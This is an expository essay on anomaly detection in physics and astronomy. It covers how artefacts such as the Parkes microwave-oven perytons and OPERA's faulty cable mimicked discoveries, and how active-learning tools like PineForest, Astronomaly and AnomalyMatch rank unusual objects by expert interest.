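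Koberinski counts machine-learning searches as indirect and gives autoencoders a modest role. They flag events, and people then have to establish whether there is a discrepancy at all. Koberinski therefore thinks it matters little that nobody fully understands how the network chooses events, because the later analysis does not rely on the network being right. Koberinski also prefers a detector that flags too many events to one that misses some, since later checks can remove false alarms but cannot recover missed events.

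This describes the triggers well but does not quite fit the two-jet searches. They use machine learning to choose events and then look for a bump, which is Koberinski's own example of direct evidence. A 5 sigma bump that survived the tests for sculpting would indicate a new particle and its mass, even if no theory had predicted it. How the classifier works would matter, because one that had learned to recognise the mass window could have created the bump. Physicists would still have to identify the particle, as CMS did with the top quark, and confirm it with a targeted search in new data.

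Historical cases support the claim that a discovery can come before the theory that explains it. Physicists established in the 1950s that some radioactive decays distinguish left from right, before they had a satisfactory theory of the force responsible. But they had found an effect that other experiments could look for. A list of events with high anomaly scores gives physicists much less to work with, unless the events share some property that another experiment can measure.

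Koberinski is less convincing in arguing that a null result from an indirect search can be very valuable because it restricts many theories at once. That is true of a precise measurement such as the muon's magnetism, which any theory that affects muons must match. An anomaly search restricts a theory only if physicists know how well the search would have detected the particle that theory predicts, and they have to establish this separately for each signal. The CMS result is strong evidence against a particle that often produces two jets with six cores each, but a particle that produces one ordinary jet and one with two cores could be fairly common and still have escaped all of the anomaly detectors.

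## Faults that look like discoveries

When ATLAS and CMS checked whether their searches could produce false bumps, they knew which steps might create one. A fault can also come from a place nobody has thought to check, such as a cable connector or a staff kitchen.

Artefacts and chance fluctuations respond differently to more data of the same kind. Take again the instrument that measures a true value of 100 with a noise of 1. Suppose the first 100 readings average 100.3 by luck, which is 3 sigma too high. After 9,900 more readings, that luck adds only 0.003 to the average, or 0.3 sigma. Now suppose that a fault adds 0.1 to every reading. It produces a 1 sigma excess after 100 readings and a 10 sigma excess after 10,000. In general, a constant error $b$ in $n$ readings with noise $\sigma$ has a significance of about

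$$Z = \frac{b\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

More data removes random fluctuation but makes an artefact look more convincing. To expose the artefact, researchers have to change a condition that affects the fault but not what they are measuring, such as the instrument they use.

### Twyman's law

Twyman's law, named after the media researcher Tony Twyman, states that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. This is a claim about base rates. If a reading could come either from a fault or from a real change, the odds are

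$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{reading})}{P(\text{real}\mid\text{reading})} = \frac{\text{rate of faults that produce it}}{\text{rate of real changes that produce it}}.$$

Suppose the number of people using a website appears to double overnight. If a logging error doubles the count once in 1,000 nights and the true number doubles once in 100,000, the odds are 100 to 1 that the figure is wrong. But a reported rise of 2% is probably right if the number of users often rises by that much. The law works best for large jumps, which are rare in most real quantities but easy for a fault to produce.

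The assumption that an anomaly is probably a fault held in the sky survey where 68% of the outliers were bogus. It can fail when a reliable instrument records something people know little about, as when the Vela satellites detected gamma-ray bursts.

Every independent check that a result passes lowers the odds that it is wrong. The law is a good reason to look for a fault first, but not to dismiss a result that has passed several checks.

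### The microwave oven at Parkes

In 2007, astronomers reported the first fast radio burst, a flash lasting a few milliseconds, found in old data from the Parkes radio telescope in Australia. Its high frequencies arrived before its low ones, which happens when radio waves cross the ionised gas between stars. The delay was long enough to suggest a source far outside our galaxy.

Parkes also recorded "perytons", which had a similar delay but clearly came from a source on Earth. They appeared in all 13 of the receiver's beams at once, although each beam covers a different patch of sky, and they occurred mostly during office hours. In 2011, astronomers pointed out that the burst's delay was within about 10% of a typical peryton's, and questioned whether the burst was real.

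Petroff, Keane and colleagues found the cause and reported it in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (2015). The observatory had installed a radio interference monitor in December 2014. Three perytons appeared in one week of January 2015, and each time the monitor recorded emission at 2.3 to 2.5 GHz, a band that microwave ovens and wireless internet use. A similar monitor 400 km away recorded such emission during only one of the three, probably by coincidence. A telescope in India was observing the same part of the sky during the third peryton and detected nothing, so the source had to be at Parkes.

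The team then heated mugs of water in the site's ovens, at first letting the ovens finish their cycles. A test on 27 February produced one peryton, but someone was using another oven at the time. A test on 12 March produced none. On 17 March the team stopped the kitchen oven by opening its door, and recorded three bright perytons at exactly those moments. The part that generates the microwaves seems to emit a brief burst as it shuts down, which escapes through the open door. Opening the door produced a peryton about half the time, and only when the telescope's angle left a clear line from the oven to the receiver.

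That last condition helped to rule out the kitchen oven as the source of the 2001 burst, because the telescope's dish had blocked the line from it. The visitors' centre had another oven, but it produced perytons with a different delay, and the centre was closed when the burst arrived at 5:50 in the morning. The burst was bright in only three beams, as a distant source would be. Perytons peaked around lunchtime, while fast radio bursts came at all hours and followed the delay law for interstellar gas much more closely. *Fast Radio Bursts* (2018) is a later review that includes a source that has burst repeatedly. An astronomer who had relied on Twyman's law in 2011 would have dismissed a real discovery because it resembled an artefact.

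### Neutrinos that arrived early

The OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. They came from CERN, 730 km away, a distance light covers in about 2.4 milliseconds. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the OPERA team reported on 23 September 2011 that more than 15,000 neutrinos had travelled about 20 parts per million faster than light. They seemed to arrive 57.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, a difference of about 6 sigma after allowing for known instrument errors.

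Physicists already had reasons to doubt the result. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow argued that neutrinos travelling faster than light should lose energy by emitting electron-positron pairs. A search for such pairs using ICARUS, another detector in the same beam, found none.

OPERA first checked the result by repeating the measurement with a different beam. CERN had originally produced the neutrinos in pulses 10,500 nanoseconds long, so the team could compare only the overall shape of the pulses with the arrival times. In autumn 2011, CERN sent pulses 3 nanoseconds long, which let the team time each neutrino separately. The team detected about 20 neutrinos, which arrived as early as before. This ruled out a mistake in the statistical matching, but the new measurement relied on the same clock.

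The team then checked the clock, which received its time from a GPS station on the surface through 8.3 km of optical fibre. In December 2011, they found that the signal took 73 nanoseconds longer than it had in 2006 and 2007. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) traces the delay to a badly connected optical cable. Too little light reached the receiving circuit, so it responded late. This put the underground clock behind the one at CERN, and the recorded arrival time of every neutrino was too early.

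Correcting this alone made the neutrinos appear to travel slower than light, which was equally strange. Giacomelli (2013), in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity*, recalls a young colleague hoping that there was no second error. But the clock's oscillator also ran slightly fast, which made the recorded times up to 74 nanoseconds too late. With both errors corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 11 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

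Stopping the search for errors once the expected answer appears is risky because a third error could have gone unnoticed, but two other measurements make that unlikely. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) used 306 muons from cosmic rays that had crossed OPERA and then LVD, a detector 160 m away. The time between the two detections shifted in August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011, so the fault had been present throughout the neutrino measurements. This check did not depend on the beam or the distance to CERN.

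The other measurement came from ICARUS, which timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses and found that they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, 2012). ICARUS used the same beam and the same GPS link to CERN as OPERA but its own underground timing equipment, so the result pointed to a fault in the equipment that only OPERA used. Another 15,000 neutrinos from OPERA would have been less informative, because the same equipment would have timed them. In May 2012, OPERA repeated its measurement with the repaired clock. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports that the neutrinos' arrival time differed from light's by 0.6 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of about 3.

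### The ozone readings that NASA kept

According to a popular story, a NASA satellite could have revealed the Antarctic ozone hole before anyone else, but software threw out the low readings as errors. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story. His *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) prints a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, who blamed the story on a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

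The software had flagged the satellite's low ozone readings as doubtful but kept them. It flagged anything below 180 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 mm thick, because nobody had reliably measured so little before 1983. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) also attributes the cutoff to how the software estimated ozone. It compared the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ranged from 200 to 650 units, and could not reliably process values far outside that range.

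In mid-1984, the team processed the data from October 1983 and noticed a sudden increase in flags over Antarctica. They suspected the instrument and compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units. But the satellite readings were correct. The station had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and its scientists later withdrew the data.

Meanwhile, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had seen ozone fall at their station, Halley Bay. Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values, but the letter went to a centre that did not run the ozone satellite. New readings from the South Pole in October 1984 matched the satellite data. In December the NASA team submitted a summary of its results to a conference, but the British team published first, in May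 1985.

The conference summary shows that somebody had looked at the flagged data before the British paper appeared, so the popular story is wrong. Farman remembered it differently. In an interview quoted in the comments under Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he said that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. His criticism of the delay was still fair, because NASA was processing its data about nine months late. Schmidt mainly blames poor communication between research groups.

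How much a second instrument helps therefore depends on how reliable it is. When the satellite and the ground station disagreed, the comparison could not show which was wrong. The satellite's normal readings elsewhere were some evidence in its favour, but the team needed further measurements to be confident.

### Pointing away from the source

Radio astronomers can often use a single telescope to test whether a signal is interference. They point it at a target, then at something else, and repeat. A signal from the target should disappear whenever the telescope points away, while local interference usually remains.

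*Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines a signal that had passed this test. The Breakthrough Listen project searches for signs of alien technology. On 29 April 2019, Parkes recorded a radio tone near 982 MHz while pointing at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The tone was less than 4 Hz wide, which is too narrow for any known natural source. Its frequency drifted slowly, as it would if the transmitter were on a moving planet. It appeared in five half-hour observations of the star over five hours, but not convincingly in any of the five-minute observations of other objects in between.

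The shorter observations were about a third as sensitive, but the tone was typically 18 times as strong as the noise, so a steady local source should still have reached about 6 times the noise in them. That left either a transmitter in that part of the sky or interference that happened to come and go in step with the observing schedule.

The team looked again in November 2020, and in 2021 they repeated the original schedule on the same dates and at the same local times. They did not find the tone again, but a distant transmitter could have stopped. Stronger evidence came from dozens of similar tones at other frequencies, which were related to the frequencies of oscillators common in electronic clocks. Sheikh and colleagues concluded that signals from local devices had mixed to produce the tone, and that their timing had matched the schedule by coincidence. Given enough interference, such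 a coincidence will eventually occur, just as noise eventually produces a 3 sigma excess.

### Shifting the data in time

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that pass through the whole Earth. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) notes that physicists cannot switch off the source or point the detector away from it. The detectors also record many brief disturbances, called glitches, that no model describes well. Physicists therefore look for events that appear in two distant detectors within the few milliseconds a wave needs to travel between them.

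Two unrelated glitches can also coincide. To measure how often, physicists shift one detector's data by an amount much longer than the travel time and search again. The two detectors' recordings of a real wave no longer line up, so any coincidence must be accidental. They repeat this with many different shifts.

If the detectors record glitches at rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, and two events count as coincident when they fall in the same interval of length $\Delta t$, the expected rate of false coincidences is

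$$r_{\text{false}} = r_1 r_2\,\Delta t.$$

*On the background estimation by time slides* (Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues, 2009) includes an example with two detectors and a coincidence window of 50 milliseconds. If each detector produces a glitch every 37 minutes, the pair gives only one false coincidence in about three years. Requiring a coincidence therefore removes nearly all the false alarms, even if nobody knows what caused the glitches.

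The shifts produce a lot of background from little data. *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025) reports that 15 days of data, shifted in steps of 0.1 seconds, are enough to measure false-alarm rates as low as one per 200,000 years.

But the shifts reuse the same glitches, so if a detector was unusually noisy during those days, every shifted version contains the extra glitches. In an example from Wąs and colleagues, 100 shifts over about four months of data estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 30%, and more shifts can't reduce the error below 2%. If one detector recorded only one glitch and the other recorded two a second, the error would stay near 100%.

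Shifting also hides any fault that affects both detectors at the same moment. LIGO once had two detectors at one site, where a single disturbance could reach both. Shifting their data separates the two signals from such a disturbance, so the estimated false-alarm rate is too low. The method works well for detectors far apart, because they share few sources of noise.

### Allowing for errors in the background

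Collider physicists understand some errors well enough to include them in the background model. The New Physics Learning Machine, which Amram and colleagues describe, compares a whole sample of data with simulated background. A neural network or similar model learns to reshape the simulated distribution to match the data, and the test measures how much this improves the fit.

If the simulation is slightly wrong, the network will find a difference even without a new particle. An extended version therefore gives each known source of error an adjustable number $\nu$, called a nuisance parameter. The test becomes

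$$t = 2\log\frac{\max_{w,\nu}\,\mathcal{L}(H_{w,\nu})}{\max_{\nu}\,\mathcal{L}(R_{\nu})}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how well a model predicts the data. $R_\nu$ is the background with the known errors adjusted, and $H_{w,\nu}$ is the same background after a network with weights $w$ reshapes it. The denominator uses the adjustment that best fits the background to the data, so the test counts only the improvement the network adds beyond that fit.

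In the earlier example, a physicist expects 10,000 collisions in each of 100 windows, but the estimate is 2% too low and the counts average 10,200. If $\nu$ scales the background in all windows together, raising it by 2% removes the discrepancy everywhere. If one window contains 10,700 collisions, no overall scale can fit both that window and the others, and an excess of about 5 sigma remains.

Physicists learn what each adjustment does by simulating the background with different settings and training a classifier to distinguish the results from the standard simulation. As in weak supervision, the classifier's output gives a ratio of densities, which they can use to calculate how the background changes with $\nu$. They must also check that the test gives the right false positive rate whatever the true value of $\nu$.

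This protects only against errors someone has listed. OPERA's scientists had included an uncertainty for the fibre delay, but it was far too small because they did not know the connection had changed. ATLAS's check with artificial data could reveal a bias without anyone naming its cause. Adjustable errors can also hide a discovery. If a new particle changed the data in the same way as a known fault, its effect would be counted as part of the adjusted background.

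### When the fault is the target

Engineers use anomaly detection to find faults. At CMS, a person on shift watches histograms of the latest data and reports anything irregular. Specialists then decide what to do and may stop taking data if the problem is serious, as *Autoencoder-based Online Data Quality Monitoring for the CMS Electromagnetic Calorimeter* (2023) explains. Automatic checks traditionally follow fixed rules, and *Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (2023) points out that writing these rules requires knowing what faults to expect.

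*Machine and Deep Learning Applications in Particle Physics* (2019) describes a prototype for monitoring the CMS experiment. CMS was monitoring 401 histograms, which usually covered up to a few hours of data, so a brief fault could go unnoticed. The prototype used an autoencoder trained on 163,684 samples from 2016. It examined much shorter periods and could in principle catch kinds of failure that nobody had seen before.

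A later system monitors the electromagnetic calorimeter, the part of CMS that measures the energy of electrons and photons. It turns the calorimeter's activity into images, scores each region with an autoencoder and corrects for normal differences between regions. It also tracks anomalies over time, because a chance fluctuation, unlike a broken channel, has usually gone by the next image.

*Anomaly Detection Based on Machine Learning for the CMS Electromagnetic Calorimeter* (Harilal, Park and Paulini, 2024) reports that the system had a very low false discovery rate when tested on faults from 2018 and 2022. *Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection System for Online Data Quality Monitoring* (2023) reports that after CMS began using the system in 2022, at the start of the collider's third run, it detected problems that the existing checks had missed. That is good evidence that it adds something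 to the fixed rules. The share of all faults it catches is harder to establish, because nobody has a complete list of them.

CICADA, the CMS trigger algorithm, also scores calorimeter energies, but the collisions it flags are stored for physicists, whereas the monitoring system's flags go to a specialist who may repair something. This is mostly because CICADA scores single collisions, while the monitoring system combines many. A new particle would be rare and could leave its energy almost anywhere in the calorimeter, so it would hardly affect an average over many collisions. A dead channel shows up in that average because it affects every collision that reaches it.

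When it is less obvious where to send an anomaly, the best guide is what it varies with. Perytons varied with office hours and the position of an oven, and OPERA's shift began and ended on dates that had nothing to do with neutrinos. Anomalies with patterns like these should go to the repair team. The ozone hole returned each southern spring and had the shape of the cold air mass over Antarctica, as one would expect from a change in the atmosphere.

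A new flag usually shows no pattern yet. Sending it to the repair team first makes sense when faults are more common than discoveries and quicker to check, provided the team keeps the data and passes on what it cannot explain. NASA's team could recover the ozone readings from October 1983 because the software had kept every reading it flagged.

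## Teaching a detector what astronomers find interesting

Sending every anomaly to a repair team works only when there are few anomalies. A sky survey records millions of objects. A detector can rank them all by anomaly score, but astronomers have time to examine only a few hundred or a few thousand. If faults fill the top of the list, the astronomers may stop before they reach a discovery.

### What fills the top of the list

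The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California, has repeatedly scanned the northern sky since 2018. SNAD, a team that combines machine learning with astronomers' judgement, searched some of its early data for unusual objects. *Anomaly detection in the Zwicky Transient Facility DR3* (Malanchev, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team reduced the light curves (records of brightness over time) of 2.25 million objects to 42 numbers each, such as how much the brightness varied. They ran three or four outlier detectors on each of three patches of sky. An expert then examined the 40 highest-scoring objects from each run, 277 in total after duplicates were removed.

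| Patch of sky | Examined | Artefacts | Already catalogued | Not catalogued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda galaxy | 101 | 80 | 14 | 7 |
| Away from the Milky Way's disc | 113 | 95 | 10 | 8 |
| In the Milky Way's disc | 63 | 13 | 42 | 8 |
| Total | 277 | 188 | 66 | 23 |

The 188 artefacts, the 68% mentioned earlier, remained after the telescope's software had filtered for false detections. Some came from satellites or aeroplanes crossing the image, and others from faulty columns of pixels or the glare around bright stars.

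One of the detectors, the isolation forest, gives artefacts high scores because they are easy to separate from other objects. Most stars vary within a limited range, but a satellite or a broken pixel can distort a light curve in almost any way. The forest picks one of the 42 numbers and a cut-off at random, splits the objects into two groups, and keeps splitting until each object is alone. Objects isolated after few splits get high scores. Suppose 1,000 stars vary in brightness by between 0 and 1 units, and a satellite produces a jump of 10. A random cut-off between 0 and 10 lies above 1 nine times out of ten, so a single split on brightness variation usually isolates the satellite.

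Well-known kinds of unusual object also rank highly. Of the 50 real objects flagged in the Milky Way's disc, 28 were Mira variables, strongly pulsating red giants that differ from most stars but that astronomers have studied for centuries. That patch had far fewer artefacts than the others, probably because variable stars are plentiful there and the team required at least 500 observations of each object instead of 100. The 23 uncatalogued objects were new finds but not necessarily new kinds of object, and included four likely supernovae and a flare on a red dwarf.

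### Learning from an expert's ratings

In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label and learns from the answers. An active search for anomalies repeats five steps:

1. Give every object an anomaly score and sort the list.
2. Show an expert the objects at the top.
3. Record how interesting the expert finds each one.
4. Use these ratings to change the scores of all the other objects.
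5. Sort the list again and return to step 2.

Here the program shows astronomers the objects they are most likely to find interesting, as a recommendation system does. Active learning usually shows people the examples that would most improve the program, which are often the hardest to classify.

SNAD has used two methods for the fourth step, both based on the isolation forest. Active Anomaly Discovery changes how much each sequence of splits contributes to the score. According to *Exploring the Universe with SNAD* (2024), it gives less weight to sequences that don't match the expert's idea of an interesting anomaly. If the expert rejects a satellite track, other objects isolated by the same splits also move down the list. PineForest discards whole trees of splits that poorly separate interesting objects from ordinary ones and replaces them with new random trees.

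Pruzhinskaya and colleagues report the results of the team's searches with these methods. In a search for supernovae among 26.5 million light curves, the team inspected 2,100 objects and found 104 that looked like supernovae, 57 of them previously unreported. Another search, for superluminous supernovae, which are much brighter than ordinary ones, started from eight known examples and about 14 million objects. The team inspected 120 candidates and found eight plausible ones, two of them new.

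### Combining rarity with predicted interest

Lochner and Bassett (2020), in *Astronomaly*, leave the detector as it is and adjust its scores afterwards. The user rates some objects from 0 (boring) to 5 (very interesting), and a second program predicts a rating $U$ for each of the others. The new score is

$$\hat S = S\,\tanh\!\left(\delta - 1 + \operatorname{arctanh}\tilde U\right), \qquad \tilde U = 0.1 + 0.85\,\frac{U}{5}, \qquad \delta = e^{d/d_0}.$$

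Here $S$ is the original anomaly score, $d$ is how far the object's measurements lie from those of the nearest rated object, and $d_0$ is the average of that distance over all objects. The formula multiplies the original score by a number between 0.1 and 1:

| Predicted rating | At a rated object | Half the average distance away | The average distance away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
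| 3 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An object almost identical to one that the user found boring loses 90% of its score. An object at the average distance from rated objects loses only 5% if its predicted rating is 0, because the program has little evidence about objects of that kind. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on rarity where the user has rated nothing similar.

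Lochner and Bassett tested the method on 61,578 galaxy images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies. They rated the 200 highest-scoring images using the volunteers' answers on whether each galaxy looked odd, then sorted the rest again. This roughly doubled the number of odd galaxies among the first 100 that a user would see. But the measurements described only a galaxy's shape, so the search would have missed "green peas", a rare type that volunteers had noticed by their colour, whatever ratings the users gave.

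The formula can lower a score but cannot raise it, so an object moves up the list only when others move down. This is a problem if interesting objects are not rare in the measurements used. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026) gives an example from Galaxy Zoo. The odd galaxies mostly lay at the edges of the data when researchers picked the shape measurements by hand. Measurements chosen by a neural network grouped the odd galaxies more tightly, but deep inside the data, where an outlier detector would not flag them.

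Lochner and colleagues therefore developed Protege, a version of Astronomaly that drops the anomaly score and predicts the user's interest directly. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Protege shows users objects with high predicted ratings and others with very uncertain ones, which helps it learn about parts of the data they have not yet explored.

### A hundred million Hubble images

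The search of the Hubble archive by O'Ryan and Gómez used AnomalyMatch, a program that learns directly from images. Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AnomalyMatch* how the program can work with few labels. It makes two copies of each unlabelled image, one slightly altered and one heavily distorted. If the neural network classifies the slightly altered copy with high confidence (95% or more, for example), that answer becomes a provisional label. Training then adjusts the network to give the same answer for the distorted copy. The network learns from thousands of unlabelled images this way, and a user corrects its mistakes between rounds of training.

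O'Ryan and Gómez began with three examples of protoplanetary discs, the dusty discs in which planets form, seen edge-on. In the early rounds, the detector also gave high scores to merging galaxies and gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of more distant ones), and the researchers added these to the examples of anomalies.

| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Images scored | 99.6 million |
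| Images labelled for training | 1,400 (375 anomalies, 1,025 ordinary) |
| Highest-scoring images inspected | 5,000 |
| Distinct objects in those images | 1,339 |
| Objects judged ordinary | 163 |
| Objects judged unusual | 1,176 |
| Unusual objects that fitted no class | 43 |

Scoring the archive took two and a half days. The 5,000 images contained so few distinct objects because the source catalogue had split many large galaxies into several entries. The objects included 629 mergers, 140 gravitational lenses and 35 jellyfish galaxies, which trail long streams of gas. Many of the lenses are only candidates that astronomers still need to model or observe further, because a spiral arm can look like a lensed arc.

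O'Ryan and Gómez found no published mention of 810 of the 1,339 objects, or 60%. The 810 include ordinary galaxies, but about 750 are unusual objects, according to the paper's breakdown by class. These include all 43 objects that fitted no class. Some of those 43 resemble jellyfish galaxies but are not in the dense clusters where such galaxies form, and some may not be galaxies.

About 88% of the distinct objects were unusual, a much higher share than in the first SNAD search. The two figures are hard to compare because the Hubble search had 1,400 labels and the SNAD search had none, and almost half of the objects in the Hubble search were mergers, which are fairly common. The 88% figure also doesn't show how many unusual objects ranked below the top 5,000. The search found no new protoplanetary discs, its original target. Hubble photographs only targets that astronomers choose, so it rarely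 captures such a disc by accident, and most of the known ones had been used as training examples.

### Which method learns fastest

In *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (September 2026), Sreejith and Nichol tested PineForest, Astronomaly and Protege on the same data with the same measurements. They searched for variable stars in 430,431 light curves from the Zwicky survey and for merging or disturbed galaxies in 283,354 galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope. Each method received 100 ratings, one at a time. They then classified the next 100 objects on each method's list without training the methods further.

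| Targets found | Protege | PineForest | Astronomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curves, first 100 | 83 | 78 | 38 |
| Light curves, next 100 | 86 | 56 | 3 |
| Images, first 100 | 19 | 70 | 29 |
| Images, next 100 | 22 | 43 | 23 |

Protege did best on light curves and worst on the first 100 images, so a test on only one kind of data would have given a misleading ranking. Astronomaly's next 100 light curves included 97 artefacts. Its formula may be partly responsible, because artefacts come in many forms and one that lies far from every rated object keeps nearly its full anomaly score.

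Lochner and Bassett recommend giving Astronomaly at least 50 to 100 ratings before first training it, so rating one object at a time may have put it at a disadvantage. Sreejith and Nichol therefore ran another test, starting each method with 15 RR Lyrae stars, a well-known type of pulsating star, and training Astronomaly and Protege on 100 new ratings at once. The share of 50 other RR Lyrae stars ranked in the top 100 then rose from 4% to 96% with Protege and from 58% to 98% with PineForest, but only from 4% to 6% with Astronomaly.

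Sreejith also belongs to SNAD, which developed PineForest, but the results do not consistently favour that method. A bigger limitation is that every target was a familiar type of object, so the tests show how quickly a program learns what a user already wants but give little evidence of whether it would find something nobody had thought to ask for.

### From millions of alerts to a few candidates

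Astronomers can take their time rating objects in an archive, but alerts about a fading explosion lose their value within days. The Rubin Observatory began its ten-year survey on 30 June 2026. It takes a new image about every 40 seconds, according to Space Daily's *A camera the size of a small car* (2026). If it sent the full seven million alerts in one night, a person spending ten seconds on each would need more than two years without a break to look through them.

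Astronomers therefore filter the stream in stages. They can first discard alerts with low reliability scores from Rubin. Services called brokers, such as Fink and Lasair, compare the alerts with catalogues of known objects and sort them into likely types. Astronomers write their own filters for what the brokers pass on, and some add an anomaly detector. The search with three autoencoders described earlier left three or four candidates a day, few enough for a person to check.

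The filters that need little compute have to come first because active learning is hard to run on a whole dataset. *Supernova scores for active anomaly detection* (2026) started from about 720 million Zwicky light curves, too many to search in full with active learning.

Language models could help near the end of this process. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini could separate real events from artefacts in three older surveys: Pan-STARRS, MeerLICHT and ATLAS. For each survey, they gave the model brief instructions and 15 examples. Each example had a new image, an earlier one, the difference between them and an astronomer's description. Gemini classified 93% of the candidates correctly on average. With only three MeerLICHT examples, its accuracy fell by about seven percentage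 points.

Specialised neural networks commonly exceed 98% accuracy, but they need large sets of labelled images and usually return only a number. Gemini also generated descriptions of the images, and 12 astronomers rated 200 of them above 4 out of 5 on average. Gemini then rated the coherence of its own answers, and the answers with low ratings tended to be the wrong ones. After the researchers added some of these difficult cases to the examples, accuracy on MeerLICHT rose from 93.4% to 96.7%. They took the new examples from the data set they used to measure the improvement, so the gain might be smaller on other data.

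The test sets also contained a far higher share of real events than a raw stream might. About half of the Pan-STARRS candidates were real, and 95% of those Gemini called real were real. If only 1% of candidates were real, the same error rates would reduce that 95% to about 17%. Stoppa and colleagues estimated that running Gemini on every Rubin alert could cost thousands of dollars a night, and each answer took several seconds. They suggested running a fast network first and using the language model only for interesting or ambiguous cases. The Gemini versions they tested are now old, so their speed, cost and accuracy are a poor guide to today's models, but it still makes sense to save slower checks for the few alerts that need them.

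### What makes something interesting

An expert's rating combines several judgements, including whether an object fits the purpose of the search. When SNAD wanted training data for a program that recognises artefacts, it ran PineForest with artefacts as the target, so a supernova would have been a false alarm. SNAD collected 1,127 images of artefacts this way.

Interest also depends on what people already know. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues divide interesting objects into three groups. "Unknown unknowns" are phenomena that no theory predicts. "Known unknowns" are those that theory predicts but nobody has reliably observed, such as pair-instability supernovae, the explosions of extremely massive stars. "Rare knowns" are types that astronomers have seen only a few times, and these can become less interesting as more are found. Astronomers have confirmed only about a dozen kilonovae (flashes from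 colliding neutron stars), so another would be exciting, but if new telescopes find thousands, the next will be routine.

A third judgement is whether anyone can learn from the object. Researchers who build curious AI agents face a version of this question, which they call the noisy TV problem. Suppose a program explores a maze and earns a reward whenever it sees something it failed to predict. This usually drives it into new rooms, but if one room contains a television showing random static, the program can stay there and collect rewards forever. It can never predict the next frame, and watching does not improve its predictions.

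*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if, for a given observer, the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let $L(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The sequence is novel if, whatever time $t$ the observer stops watching, there are always later items with a larger error. It is learnable if the error for any given item falls as the observer sees more of the items before it. Static fails both tests because its later frames are no harder to predict than its earlier ones, and seeing more frames does not reduce the error.

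The definition suggests that a telescope search should stop treating random streaks from cosmic rays as interesting, however strange each one looks. An outlier detector has no such rule and can keep giving these streaks high scores. A light curve with an unfamiliar but repeating pattern is more promising, because further observations make it easier to predict.

Learnability does not separate discoveries from artefacts, though. Malanchev and colleagues found what looked like four variable stars close together, brightening and fading in step. One was a real Mira variable, and the other three were artefacts around it. The artefacts' behaviour was easy to predict, but it only revealed something about the telescope. An astronomer would lose interest after learning this, but it might interest an engineer.

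How much astronomers can learn from an object also depends on the instruments available. They may learn almost nothing from a single faint flash if it fades before another telescope can observe it. The record of that flash may become valuable later if similar flashes keep appearing or a larger telescope opens. A low rating reflects what someone could do with an object at the time, so it is a poor reason to delete the record.

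### Could expert taste hide a discovery?

A program trained on experts' ratings may give low ranks to objects that the experts do not recognise. Suppose astronomers at Parkes had trained such a program and rated the perytons from their microwave ovens as boring. If the program relied heavily on the delay between frequencies, it might also have ranked the first fast radio burst at the bottom, and nobody would have looked closely enough to notice how it differed from them.

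Lochner and Bassett's formula partly addresses this objection, since it hardly penalises objects that are unlike anything the user has rated. But a discovery can still be penalised if it resembles a known artefact in the measurements the program uses. Better measurements would help. For example, a program that also compared the signals in the telescope's beams could have distinguished the burst from the perytons.

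Ranking by rarity alone also hides discoveries. If an astronomer has time to inspect 277 objects and 188 of them are artefacts, only 89 inspections are left for everything else. A useful comparison therefore looks at what each ranking would miss with the same amount of inspection.

Active searches have found objects that nobody was looking for. AnomalyMatch gave high scores to lensed quasars, which appear as several bright points around a galaxy, before it had seen any labelled examples. Sreejith and Nichol used Protege and PineForest together to inspect 10,000 Euclid images without choosing target classes in advance. They found 799 unusual objects, including 202 ring galaxies and nine possible gravitational lenses that were missing from the published catalogues they checked. Lochner's best example is SAURON, a ring-shaped radio source found with Astronomaly. It resembles no known source,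 and astronomers still do not know what produced it.

These cases show that a search guided by ratings can still find the unexpected. They cannot show how often ratings cause a search to overlook it, because nobody knows what the searches missed. Most of the finds also belonged to types that astronomers recognised once they saw them.

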